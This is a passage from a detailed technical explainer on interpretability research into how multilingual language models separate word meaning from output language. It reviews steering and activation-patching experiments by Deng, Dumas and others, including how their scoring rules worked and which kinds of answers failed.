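If the word and language parts of a double swap succeeded or failed independently, the double swap would work in about 74% of trials (0.75 × 0.98). It actually worked in 64%, about 65 fewer successes than expected. "Fish" accounts for a third of this shortfall, and "run", "dog" and "red" account for most of the rest. "Cat" and "here" did slightly better in the double swap than in the word swap.

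The two figures come from slightly different settings. For the double swap, the researchers kept the word strength at 0.05 but lowered the language strength from 0.40 to 0.35. The language swap alone succeeds 98% of the time at either strength, so the 74% figure stays the same. At a language strength of 0.40, the double swap succeeded only 59% of the time, which widens the gap to 15 points.

 

Results at other settings suggest that much of this gap depends on the chosen strengths, so it may not be a good measure of how far meaning and language are entangled in the model. With a word strength of 0.10 and a language strength of 0.35, the double swap succeeded 53% of the time, slightly more often than the word swap alone at 0.10 (51%).

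The researchers may also have missed the best combination, because they searched only within 0.05 of the best strengths for the separate swaps. With the word strength at 0.05, the success rate rose from 48% to 59% to 64% as they lowered the language strength from 0.45 to 0.40 to 0.35, the lowest value they tried. The language swap works just as well at 0.25 and 0.30, so lowering the language strength further might have narrowed the gap.

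The other two tasks had no such shortfall. For countries, the separate swaps succeeded 96% and 93% of the time. If those successes were independent, the double swap would succeed 89% of the time, and it reached 90%. For verbs, the separate rates were 48% and 23%, which would give 11%, but the double swap reached 19%. The verb successes weren't independent because they were concentrated in a few easy cases, such as giving a verb's first letter.

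### What counts as a right answer

All these rates depend on which answers the researchers accepted. The model could produce up to five tokens, and its answer normally counted if it contained an accepted word anywhere, regardless of capitalization. Accepted words of fewer than four letters had to stand alone, so that "te" inside a longer word wouldn't count as the Spanish pronoun for "you".

That exception did not apply in the translation task, where any answer that began with an accepted word counted. The researchers added this rule because the model sometimes produced the right word and then kept going, as with "Rotwein", German for "red wine". That seems fair for "red", since the steering has clearly worked. But the same rule would also accept "hundert" ("hundred") as "dog", because it begins with "Hund", and "dunkel" ("dark") as "you", because it begins with "du".

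The lists of accepted answers are generous. For "learn", they include Spanish "saber" and French "savoir", which both mean "to know". French "grand" ("big" or "great") counts as "good", and German "Flucht" ("escape") counts as "run". The researchers refined the lists by looking for correct answers that earlier scoring had marked wrong. This is a sensible way to catch missing verb forms, but it means they settled what to accept after seeing the model's answers. A list written beforehand probably would not have included "Flucht".

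Still, lenient scoring probably doesn't explain much of the success. "Run" has the longest lists, with 24 accepted forms across the three languages, but reached only 63% in the word swap, while "red" has six and reached 90%. The scoring also accepted only about 1% of the double swaps with a word strength of zero, where the model was producing words in the target language with no push towards the target word. Accidental matches must therefore be rare, at least when the model isn't being pushed towards a word. Near misses such as "savoir" are harder to assess, because the researchers don't report success rates under a stricter rule.

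They also chose the steering strengths on the same trials that they report. This hardly matters for the language swap, since four neighbouring strengths all give 98%. For the word swap, they selected one strength out of twenty using all 330 trials, so overfitting is unlikely. It is less clear whether 0.05 would suit a twelfth word, because success falls quickly at higher strengths. They could have tested this by choosing the strength on some of the words and trying it on the rest.

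### English in every question

Amplifying the same features for "red" by the same amounts produces "rojo", "rouge" or "rot", depending on which language component is active. This is the strongest part of the results. Later layers must be able to turn the same inserted content into any of the three words.

That content could still be the English word. Every question names its word in English, so the model might translate "red" as usual. This would also explain why the steered French answer is as probable as the answer to a direct question about "red".

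The language swap narrows the possibilities a little, because its edits begin at layer 14 and can still change the answer from "amour" to "amor" or "Liebe". So up to that depth, the model keeps the word in a form it can turn into any of the three languages, though that form may be English. Swapping only the later features of each word component would show whether the effect depends on the English word at the input. A more direct test is to ask about a non-English word, as Dumas and colleagues did.

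## Why do some attempts give part of a word, a wrong form or a rival word?

About a quarter of word swaps and just over a third of double swaps failed, but most of these failures still produced real words in the intended language. Deng and colleagues sorted the failures by how close the answer came to the intended one, and listed the tokens that competed with "rojo", "rouge" and "rot". Some of these tokens are also candidates when the model answers a direct question, so they don't come from steering. Others seem to come from the component for "red", from the language component, or from traces of the prompted word that the ablation did not remove.

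### What the failed answers contained

| Outcome | Word swap | Double swap |
|---|---|---|
| Partial success, related to the target word or language | 54 | 175 |
| Partial success, other kinds | 10 | 27 |
| Total failure | 19 | 47 |
| All failures | 83 | 249 |

An answer counts as a "partial success" if it is linked to either the target word or the target language, which is a generous standard. The wrong answers were usually one or more other words in the target language. A word swap isn't supposed to change the language, so an unrelated French word in reply to a question about French is hardly progress towards "red". The high shares of partial successes (77% and 81%) therefore show that the language was usually right, but they are much weaker evidence of how often part of the meaning came through.

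Among the answers that failed completely in the word swap, six were correct for some other word or language, six blended the prompted word with the target, four were nonsense, and three were fluent but irrelevant. In the double swap, 19 answers gave a third word in the third language, which was neither the language of the question nor the target language. Another 13 gave a third word in the language of the question.

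Nonsense was rare in both translation tests, so the edits evidently left the model able to write. In the double swap, any nonsense must be among the 15 total failures that the researchers grouped as "other", so it makes up at most 6% of the failures. On the verb task, by contrast, 634 of 914 failed double swaps (69%) were nonsense, including "few few few few few" and "AddTagHelper", a term from web programming.

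The model also rarely kept the original word. The researchers had a label for answers that translated the prompted word, but in the double swap these were too few to get their own category, and they account for at most 25 of the 249 failures. Ablating "love" nearly always removes "amour", so the difficulty is in getting the right word to replace it.

These counts are slightly higher than the 82 failed word swaps and 237 failed double swaps that the success rates imply. The researchers may have sorted the failures before they finished revising the lists of accepted answers.

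None of the categories is for misspelled or cut-off words, and Deng and colleagues give no example of either. However, their lists of accepted answers include the beginnings of some words. For "love" in French, the list includes "aim", which is the start of "aimer" but not a French word itself. The lists also include "renmin", the start of "renminbi", for China's currency and "Zlo", the start of "Zloty", for Poland's. The researchers revised these lists after looking at the model's answers, so some answers probably broke off partway through a word or continued in a way that didn't form one. Answers were limited to five tokens, so a long word after an article and a quotation mark might also have been cut off.

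### Words in pieces

Pieces of words are common among the most probable first tokens, even without steering. When the researchers asked directly for "love" in Spanish, "Amo" had a probability of 7.0% and "amo" 5.1%. For "love" in German, "Lie" had 4.8%, and for "red" in French, "Rou" had 4.7%. When a word swap steered the model from "love" to "rouge", the probability of "Rou" fell to 1.8%.

The pieces appear because a model can write the same word in several ways. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, normally splits a given word in one fixed way. But as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) explains, other sequences of tokens can spell the same word. In its example, the tokenizer always splits "sampler" into "sam" and "pler", while "s", "ample" and "r" would produce the same text. Similarly, a model can write "Rouge" as one token or as "Rou"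 followed by "ge", and the probability of the word is the sum over all such routes:

$$P(\text{Rouge}) = p(\text{Rouge}) + p(\text{Rou})\,p(\text{ge} \mid \text{Rou}) + \dots$$

After the word swap, the first term is 30%. Even if "ge" always followed "Rou", the second term would add only 1.8 percentage points, so counting only whole-word tokens understates the probability of the right answer only slightly.

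The piece may also begin a different word or already be a complete one, and a list of first tokens can't distinguish these cases. "Rou" begins "route" and "roux" (red-haired), and "Lie" begins both "Liebe" and "Lied" (German for "song"). "Amo" is a complete Spanish word meaning "I love" or "master", but it is also the start of "Amor". "Sang", for "blood", is a complete word in French but only part of one in Spanish.

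Most research on how models put words together concerns reading. The early layers join the pieces of a split word or name into one representation, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did this with the name "Beats Music". In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on pairs of prompts to find where this happens for English, and traced it to a two-stage process in layer 1 of the model Llama2-7B.

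The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, though sometimes in later layers. Models that represent a token's position by rotating vectors, as Gemma 2 does, needed one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe to tell from early activations whether the joining had succeeded. Given one success and one failure, the probe ranked the success higher 94% to 97% of the time, depending on how much context it had.

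How a model reads word pieces also affects how it writes, because after writing "Rou" it must process that token before choosing the next one. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) describes pieces as intermediate units on the way to a full word, and notes that the same piece, such as "the" in "they" and "either", can have different activations in different words. To finish "Rouge", the model therefore has to keep track of which word it is writing.

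This suggests why steering toward a meaning doesn't guarantee the right spelling. The component for "red" comes from prompts that contain the whole English word, and it can favour any token that begins a French expression for red. The next token, "ge", has nothing to do with red on its own and is likely only if the model processes "Rou" as an unfinished "Rouge". All the word components also begin in layer 0, so an edit that continued while the model was processing "Rou" would change activations in the early layers that join word pieces. That could disturb the spelling, but this is an inference, because none of these studies examined steered answers.

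### A right start with the wrong ending

Even when the first token is a complete word, the model can extend it into a different word. Deng and colleagues found that this was common in translation. For example, "rot" was extended to "Rotwein" ("red wine").

An answer can easily run on into a longer word because of how tokens handle spaces. A token at the start of a word usually includes the space before it, but nothing in the token marks where the word ends. After "Rot", the word is finished only if the next token begins with a space, a line break or punctuation. If the next token is "wein" without a space, the word becomes "Rotwein". After the word swap, the two spellings of "rot" had a combined probability of 86%, but the bare word "rot" could make up less than 86% of the answers because some could continue into a longer word.

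German is probably more prone to this than French or Spanish, since it writes compounds as one word. In French, the same association with wine would give "vin rouge", where "rouge" is still a separate word. The researchers don't report how often such continuations occurred in each language. They counted "Rotwein" as a success, so it doesn't appear among the failures.

Deng and colleagues don't state whether they repeated the edit for every token the model generated, and "Rotwein" is compatible with either method. If they did repeat it, the features for "red" were still active when the word should have ended, and might have favoured something associated with red, such as wine. If they edited only the prompt, the model produced "wein" without a further edit, though it could still draw on the altered activations at earlier positions.

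The repeated words on the verb task are consistent with an edit that continues at every step, but they don't prove it. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they steered grammar in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They edited each step of the answer, but only at the last token position, to keep the output from degenerating. Even so, when they set features to extreme values, the model often produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. A simple check for translation would be to steer only the first token of the answer, let the model finish without steering, and count how often "Rotwein" appears.

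### "Roja", "rote" and "roten"

Some answers have the right meaning in a different grammatical form. The dictionary form of "red" is "rojo" in Spanish and "rot" in German. Spanish also has the feminine form "roja", and German adds endings such as "-e" and "-en" when the adjective comes before a noun. The table gives these inflected forms as a percentage of all the forms of "red" in the five most probable tokens. The double swap has two figures because the researchers could reach each language from two others.

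| How the model was led to "red" | Spanish "roja" | German "rote" and "roten" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3 | 11 |
| Word swap from "love" | 5 | 6 |
| Double swap from "love" | 10 and 13 | 18 and 19 |

The word swap makes inflected forms slightly more common in one language and slightly less common in the other. The double swap, which also replaces the language component, makes them more common in both, so the language component is the most likely cause of the increase.

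Articles follow the same pattern. "El", Spanish for "the", has a probability of about 6% to 9% after the swaps that replace the language component with the Spanish one, but it isn't among the five most probable tokens for the direct question or the word swap. Like the lowercase "rouge" in the double swap, the articles may come from the unfinished sentences that supplied the language components. Amplifying these components could make the model start a phrase instead of giving a dictionary entry, and "rote" is correct in a phrase such as "die rote Katze" ("the red cat"). These figures cover only one target word, though, and leave out forms below the top five.

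Wrong forms rarely appear among the failures because Deng and colleagues wanted to count errors of meaning but not errors of grammar. They accepted "roja", "rote" and "roten" for "red", and even "coureur" ("runner") for "run". A few forms would still count as failures. For example, "corriendo", Spanish for "running", matches none of the eight accepted answers for "run", though the researchers don't say whether the model ever wrote it.

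A study by Brinkmann and colleagues may explain why a word's form can change while its meaning stays the same. They studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Both are open models with about eight billion parameters. For each language and each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on middle-layer activations. They then listed the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe and compared the lists between languages.

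The lists overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers ablated all the features that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

To see whether such features affect what a model writes, the researchers also steered translations between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature for tense, number or gender to a multiple of its highest recorded activation, then used the probes to check whether that property had changed in the translation. One feature was often enough, for example to produce a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, but for some properties it often failed. The researchers had to tune the steering strength for each property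 and language. Steering rarely changed other grammatical properties.

If Gemma 2 2B also represents gender and number separately from word meanings, replacing "love" with "red" would not determine the word's ending. The English question wouldn't determine it either, because "red" has the same form in every context. A weak influence from elsewhere, such as the language component, could then be enough to turn "rojo" into "roja". Changing one property might also affect another. In the study by Brinkmann and colleagues, features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties.

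This link between the two studies is an inference. Brinkmann and colleagues worked with other models and a single layer, and Deng and colleagues didn't check whether their components contain features for gender or number.

The table also does not support the simplest version of the idea, in which "red" takes on the gender of "love". After the word swap, the share of feminine "roja" rose even though "amor" is masculine, and the share of "rote", the form German uses after "die" with a feminine noun, fell even though "Liebe" is feminine.

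### Blood, Lagos and "on foot"

Unlike pieces of words, rivals such as "blood" seem to become more probable with steering. When the researchers asked directly for "red" in Spanish, "Sang" wasn't among the five most probable tokens, so its probability was at most 1.9%. After the word swap from "love", it was 5.7%, at least three times as high. In French, "Sang" and "sang" had a combined probability of 5.1% when the researchers started from the Spanish question and changed both word and language.

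One possible reason is that the component contains only part of what the model computes when it processes "red". A direct question also activates the features that the researchers filtered out, and some of these may help the model distinguish the colour from things associated with it. If so, the component would raise both "rojo" and "sangre", with less difference between them. Amplifying the component further would not solve this, because strong amplification can raise the rival word more than the target, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain.

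The country task shows such competition more clearly. When asked directly for Nigeria's capital, the model gave Abuja a probability of 85% and Lagos, the country's largest city, 11%. The researchers then asked about China's language and swapped in the components for "Nigeria" and "capital". Lagos now had 73% and Abuja 23%. When they started with a question about China's currency instead, Abuja had 70% and Lagos 25%. The more probable city depended on the original question, even though the same target components were swapped in.

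Lagos didn't lower the success rate, because the model's full answer named both cities and an accepted word could appear anywhere in it. The same rule makes many articles and quotation marks harmless. "Le" is the second most probable token after the double swap from German "love" to French "red", at 6.7%, and can lead to "le rouge", which counts as correct. "La", at 3.4%, is riskier because the French name of the colour is masculine, so the model may follow "la" with a different, feminine noun. A quotation mark doesn't restrict which word can follow, but it uses up one of the five tokens.

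Other answers come close in meaning without containing an accepted word. When Deng and colleagues steered from "love" to "run" in French, the model answered "à pied" ("on foot"). They describe nearly correct answers like this as rare. French for running as a sport is "course à pied", and "course" is an accepted answer, so the model may have produced the second half of a correct expression. It may instead have given a related idea, as with "blood" for "red", and the answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

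### Traces of the prompted word

Some answers combine the target with what is left of the prompted word's meaning. Steering away from "fish" often produced words related to water, such as those for "ocean", "sea", "river" or "boat". Steering from "fish" to "here" produced the word for "sea" in both Spanish and German, and steering from "fish" to "run" produced a word for "river" in Spanish.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents "fish" partly through other knowledge about water, which lies outside the component they ablated. This knowledge remains after the ablation and combines with the target word. The sea fits "here" because it is a place, and a river fits "run" because rivers run.

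This would follow from the way scores add up. A word with some support from both the amplified meaning and the leftover knowledge can beat the correct answer, which has support only from the amplified meaning. In an invented example with two possible German answers, amplifying "here" adds 3 to the score of "hier" and 1.5 to that of "Meer" ("sea"), because the sea is a place. If leftover knowledge about water adds another 2 to "Meer", its total of 3.5 gives it a probability of 62%. Without the leftover knowledge, "hier" would have a probability of 82%.

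The method of finding components is likely to miss some features, which then remain after the ablation. For example, a feature for water may be active at "fish" but be left out of the component because it isn't among the five strongest or doesn't match a feature in the next layer closely enough to be linked to it. "Here" and "run" are also among the harder targets to reach, so the steering towards them may have been too weak to override the remaining features.

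The researchers call their evidence anecdotal. They classed only six of the 83 failed word swaps as blends of this kind, and counted all six as total failures even though the sea answers were in the right language. They also don't report success rates by prompted word, so it isn't clear whether "fish" is harder to remove than the other ten words. One test would be to ablate the water features that are active in the "fish" prompts too. If the explanation is right, "sea" should become less likely and "here" more likely.

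The original instruction can also affect the output after steering. On the verb task, the researchers tried to make the model capitalise a verb instead of doing the task in the prompt. When the prompted task was to give the past tense, the model wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word", and when it was to give an antonym, the model wrote "The Opposite of". The capitals came from the target component, but the words still described the original task. The researchers conclude that the model spreads information about the prompted task over many layers and features, beyond even the fairly large components they ablated.

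## Does it still work when the input word is not English?

It does, at least for simple nouns in widely used languages. Dumas and colleagues gave models French words to translate into Chinese, with no English in the prompt, and swapped in a different activation to make them answer with the Chinese word for something else. This also worked with an activation averaged over five language pairs, which is hard to explain if a model represents each meaning separately in each language.

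### Prompts without English

Each prompt gives five translations and starts a sixth. A German-to-Italian prompt has lines such as *Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio"*, where both words mean "village". The last line gives the German word "Buch" ("book") and ends at the opening quotation mark of the Italian answer. The prompt contains no instruction, so the model must infer the task from the examples.

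The words come from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, with translations from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. To score an answer, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted word. They only paired words whose translations shared no first tokens.

The main test used 200 pairs of prompts, with 38 prompted words and 41 target words. Each pair had one French-to-Chinese translation prompt and one German-to-Italian translation prompt. In the researchers' example, the prompted word in the French-to-Chinese prompt is "lemon", and the target word, "book", comes from the German-to-Italian prompt.

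### What the final position contains at each layer

In the first experiment, the researchers ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on both prompts. They copied the vector at the final position of the prompt, the opening quotation mark, after one layer of the German-to-Italian run and pasted it into the same place in the French-to-Chinese run. They repeated this for each layer.

| Layer of the pasted vector | Most probable answer |
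|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "柠檬", Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" |
| About 16 to 31 | "libro", Italian for "book" |

Up to layer 11, the pasted vector makes no difference because the final position doesn't yet contain information about the particular translation. Later layers add that information from the French-to-Chinese prompt as usual. Dumas and colleagues checked this using prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so there was no correct answer to carry over. Up to layer 11, vectors from these prompts did not change translation accuracy. When they also replaced the quotation marks with "@", vectors from layers 5 to 11 still did little harm. At that depth, the position apparently holds a general marker for where an answer goes.

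From layer 12, the final position holds the output language, and later layers no longer replace it. It doesn't hold the meaning yet, so the model still takes that from the French word "citron" and writes "limone". From about layer 16, the final position holds the meaning too, so the pasted vector transfers both language and meaning. The researchers confirmed that the meaning is present by pasting vectors into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. From layer 16, the model could repeat the Italian word for "book".

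The language changed on its own between layers 12 and 16, which fits both of the hypotheses that Dumas and colleagues set out, so it doesn't show that the model represents language and meaning separately. If the two are independent, the model adds the language to the final position first and the meaning a few layers later. If they are entangled, the model could still set the output language to Italian first, then translate the German word "Buch" with a German-to-Italian routine. A vector from layers 12 to 16 would then contain only the choice of Italian. Pasted into the French prompt, it would start a French-to-Italian routine, which also gives "limone". After layer 16, the vector would represent "libro" as a whole, with no separate part for the meaning. A successful word swap would produce "book" in Chinese, but this didn't appear at any layer.

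### Moving the meaning from its own position

To get that combination, the researchers edited the activations at the word instead of at the end of the prompt. They copied the vectors at the last token of "Buch" over those at the last token of "citron", at a chosen layer and all later ones. They edited several layers because the meaning seems to reach the final position gradually, between about layers 16 and 20.

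This gave the Chinese word for "book" ("书") a very high probability for any starting layer from 0 to 15. With a later start, the meaning "lemon" had already reached the final position, and the answer stayed "柠檬". So the swap from the earlier sections works when the prompted word is French and the target word comes from German text. Since the pasted vectors came from a prompt that asked for Italian but the answer was in Chinese, the final position must get the output language mainly from other parts of the prompt, probably the worked examples.

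Both hypotheses also allow this result. If the model had an entry for the German word "Buch" and a routine for translating German into Chinese, it could produce "书" from the pasted vectors without any shared representation.

### Averaging over languages

Dumas and colleagues designed the next experiment to succeed only if the first hypothesis was true. They ran five prompts about "book", each with a different pair of languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, they averaged the five vectors at the word's last token, then pasted the averages into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

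If each vector is the sum of a meaning and a language, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language } i}$$

The meaning is the same in all five, so averaging keeps it at full strength, while the language parts partly cancel. For example, if the language parts were equally long and at right angles to one another, their average would be $1/\sqrt{5}$ (about 45%) as long as each one. The model should therefore translate the average at least as well as a vector from a single language pair.

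If the representations are entangled, they share no common term for averaging to preserve. The average mixes the entries for "Buch", "boek", "libro" and so on, each at a fifth of its strength, and may not correspond to any word. The model would also have to run several translation routines on the same vector. Dumas and colleagues expected the routines to interfere with one another and make "书" less probable.

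Instead, "书" became more probable than with a single language pair. The researchers plot the increase with 95% confidence intervals but don't give a number for its size, so the evidence is the direction of the change. Even no change would have counted against the entanglement hypothesis, which predicted a drop.

Averaging helps because it mixes languages, not because it smooths out the peculiarities of individual prompts. When the researchers averaged vectors from five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their worked examples, "书" didn't become more probable. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which languages that represent a word well outweigh one that represents it badly.

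Such a vote could help when a word has two senses. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", but few languages use one word for both. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging with another model and found that some of the apparent gains came from choosing the right sense of such words rather than from better translation. That makes the gains less impressive, but the vote still requires the languages to have something in common.

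One gap in the argument against entanglement is that Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained "book" itself. A model with separate entries could have used that part without translating anything. Körner and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out English and both languages of the edited prompt, and for most language pairs the model still did about as well as in ordinary translation, or better.

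The second gap is the assumption that entangled representations would interfere, even though all five routines would promote the same Chinese word. If each responded in proportion to how much of its own entry was present, five routines at a fifth of their strength would together support "书" as much as one at full strength. Real networks are not that linear, so some loss seems likely, but Dumas and colleagues didn't measure how much. They could have done so by averaging the vector for "Buch" with those for four unrelated words. If a one-fifth share were enough to produce "书", the averaging test would be much weaker evidence about entanglement.

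### Other models and a different task

The order of language and meaning was the same in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The stage with the Italian word for "lemon" was less pronounced in the last three, which suggests that the language and the meaning reach the final position closer together. Averaging over languages improved translation in all four models and in Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual, so the effect is not limited to models trained mostly on English.

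The researchers also tested whether a model can use an averaged meaning for something other than translation. They wrote prompts that paired words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a word without a definition. They replaced the vectors at that word with the average for a different word, taken from prompts in several languages, and let the model write the definition.

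A separate model scored how similar each definition was in meaning to those in BabelNet. Definitions generated from averaged meanings scored at least as well as those generated with the word itself in the prompt. Scores were similar whether the averages came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts, so the language model seems to represent "book" in much the same way when translating it and when defining it.

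This was also the test that covered Gemma 2 2B, the model that Deng and colleagues steered, and the trends were the same when it wrote definitions in English, French and Estonian. A definition can get a high similarity score for being about the right thing even if its details are wrong. But the model had to write a whole phrase about the target word, which is harder than choosing the word's first token.

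### Which comes first?

These results seem to contradict those of Deng and colleagues. In Gemma 2 2B, word components start in the first layer and language components start no earlier than layer 14. In Llama 2 7B, however, the language seems to come before the meaning.

The studies examined different tokens, which explains most of the conflict. Deng and colleagues collected features at every token of the prompt, including the word itself, where the model can start processing the meaning immediately. The order that Dumas and colleagues found applies only to the final position, where the meaning is available only after the model has moved it there from the word. When Dumas and colleagues edited the word's own position, the swap worked from layer 0, which is consistent with the early word components.

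The studies also measured different things. Patching the final position shows by which layer that position has the information and no longer collects it from the rest of the prompt. It doesn't show when the information first appears in the model or when the model uses it. Ablation can pick out features that help to write French many layers after the output language is set. Information about the output language can therefore reach the final position before the meaning does, even if the features that matter most for producing that language are in late layers.

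Qian and Scherrer (2026) re-examined the order in *Language Defaults Before Content*, using whole sentences and newer models. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, and copied the vector at the final position from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied vectors from runs on different sentences, which could transfer a language but not the right content.

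In Gemma 3 4B, copying a vector from layer 16 of a run that translated into English switched the output to English, whichever sentence the vector came from. At layer 17, the choice of sentence began to matter. In a set of runs where the output language stayed the same, a vector from the right sentence raised the translation's overlap with a reference translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while a vector from another sentence lowered it by 2.4 points.

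A reading test with four answer choices per question showed the same step more clearly. Between layers 16 and 17, accuracy rose from 22% to 71% with vectors from the right question, but stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing with vectors from other questions.

A specific language other than English usually became fixed at a later layer. For closely related pairs, such as Swedish and a written form of Norwegian, outputs switched language at about layer 24, and rarely even then. At most 12% of outputs changed from Norwegian to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for switches to English. The table compares these results with the earlier ones by giving the layer from which each study detected the meaning and the language.

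| Model (number of layers) | Positions examined | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26) | All | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Final | About 16 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | Final | 17 | 16 for English, 24 for close relatives |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32) | Final | 19 | 18 for English, 28 for close relatives |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Final | 14 | 13 for English, 24 for close relatives |

The final position first receives a rough choice of language, then the content, and only later the distinction between similar languages, so "language before meaning" is too simple. Italian is probably chosen in the first stage, since Qian and Scherrer found early switches for other widely used languages written in the Latin alphabet. The late stage is consistent with where the language components are in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change of language was spread over several layers, so the first two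 stages were harder to tell apart.

The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel research on how multilingual models recall facts, which found that the content came before the language. Qian and Scherrer also point out that patching one position can't show where in the network the model computed the information found there.

### Attention heads that carry meanings

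The meaning has to reach the final position through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head reads from earlier positions and adds its output to the residual stream at the current one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, which it calls concept induction heads.

Their test uses words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeats the string up to "w". A second version replaces the first half with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy. The researchers copied the output of one attention head from the intact prompt into the second version, at the position just before "w", and measured whether "ax" became more probable one step later. A head that copies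 single tokens would raise only the probability of "w", so a head that also raises the probability of "ax" has probably copied the whole word.

The heads that scored well on this test tended to attend to the last token of a word, which is also where Dumas and colleagues pasted in meanings. They overlapped little with the heads that copied single tokens. Disabling the concept heads in Llama 2 7B made the model worse at translating words and finding synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the token heads disabled instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on far less text.

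Feucht and colleagues then used the translation prompts from Dumas and colleagues to test what information the concept heads carry. They copied these heads' outputs at the final position of a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and pasted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. When they pasted the outputs of about 80 heads from a prompt about "child", for example, the model still answered in Chinese, but with the word for "child".

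The reverse also worked with function vector heads, which carry information about the task the model should perform. Pasting the outputs of these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian.

In the first experiment in Llama 2 7B, pasting the whole vector at the final position never changed the meaning alone, because by the time the vector contained the meaning, it also contained the language. Feucht and colleagues changed the meaning at that same position without changing the language by pasting only the outputs of selected heads. This result is more direct evidence of separate representations than the order in which meaning and language arrive.

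The separation between language and meaning isn't perfect. Pasting the function vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt didn't make the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt produce Italian. Changing the language worked best on the same pair of prompts where changing the meaning worked worst. In both Llama models, the head with the highest score for copying concepts was also the strongest function vector head, so some heads may carry information about both meaning and language.

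Similar groups of heads appear when models translate sentences. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models example translations with one of two faults. The translations were either in a mixture of languages, or in the right language but paired with the wrong sentences. The researchers then identified the heads whose normal outputs best repaired each fault.

In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for each fault had an overlap of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either), so two groups of 100 heads would share about 23. Steering about 1% of the heads of each kind let the model translate without instructions or examples about as well as it did when the prompt named the languages. The researchers could also steer the meaning heads in one translation direction using outputs collected in another, with little loss of quality. All 20 directions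 had English on one side, though, so this study can't show whether the same heads would work for French to Chinese.

### Nouns, first tokens and quotation marks

Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token of each translation, which may also begin a different word. This ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the results. Feucht and colleagues let the model write ten tokens and looked for the accepted word in the output, and the definition test didn't depend on the first token.

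*Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a stricter test that required the whole answer to match an accepted word exactly. It used 768 prompt pairs per language, with models for English and either Japanese, Hindi or Bengali. Patching the word's position still transferred meanings between languages, but only when the patching started in the early layers. This agrees with the finding that a patch comes too late once the final position has collected the original meaning.

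The prompt format is a more serious limitation. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues warned in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), an earlier version of their study, that they had used only very simple translation prompts and that language and meaning might be entangled in subtler ways. Every prompt had five examples in the same layout, which specified exactly what the model should do with whatever meaning it got from the last line. Feucht and colleagues reused these prompts, so their patching results share the limitation. In the experiments on whole sentences, which used other layouts, language and meaning were also partly separate, but those experiments didn't replace the meaning of one word with that of another.

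The choice of words may also favour shared representations. Things like books and lemons are easy to picture, and many languages have an ordinary word for each. Körner and colleagues used a wider range of words, including abstract ones such as "poverty", but they also used only nouns. Deng and colleagues swapped verbs and adjectives, but these were all in English in the prompt.

Dumas and colleagues mention the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as an example of a meaning they didn't study. Most languages have no single word for it, so researchers couldn't average it over five language pairs in the same way.

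## Is the shared meaning neutral, or is it English?

Averaging a word's activations over several languages provides evidence against the model having a separate entry for the word in each language, but it can't show that the shared meaning is language-neutral. If a model turned every input word into its English equivalent, the vectors for German "Buch" and Dutch "boek" would both contain English "book", and averaging them would preserve the English word just as well as it would a neutral meaning.

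Researchers disagree about how large a role English has. A model might translate foreign words into English, work in English, and translate the result at the end. It might instead use meanings that are equally close to all its languages. Or it might use meanings that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because most of its training text was English. For models trained mostly on English, this last view fits the evidence best, though few experiments were designed to rule out the others.

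### "Flower" on the way from "fleur" to "花"

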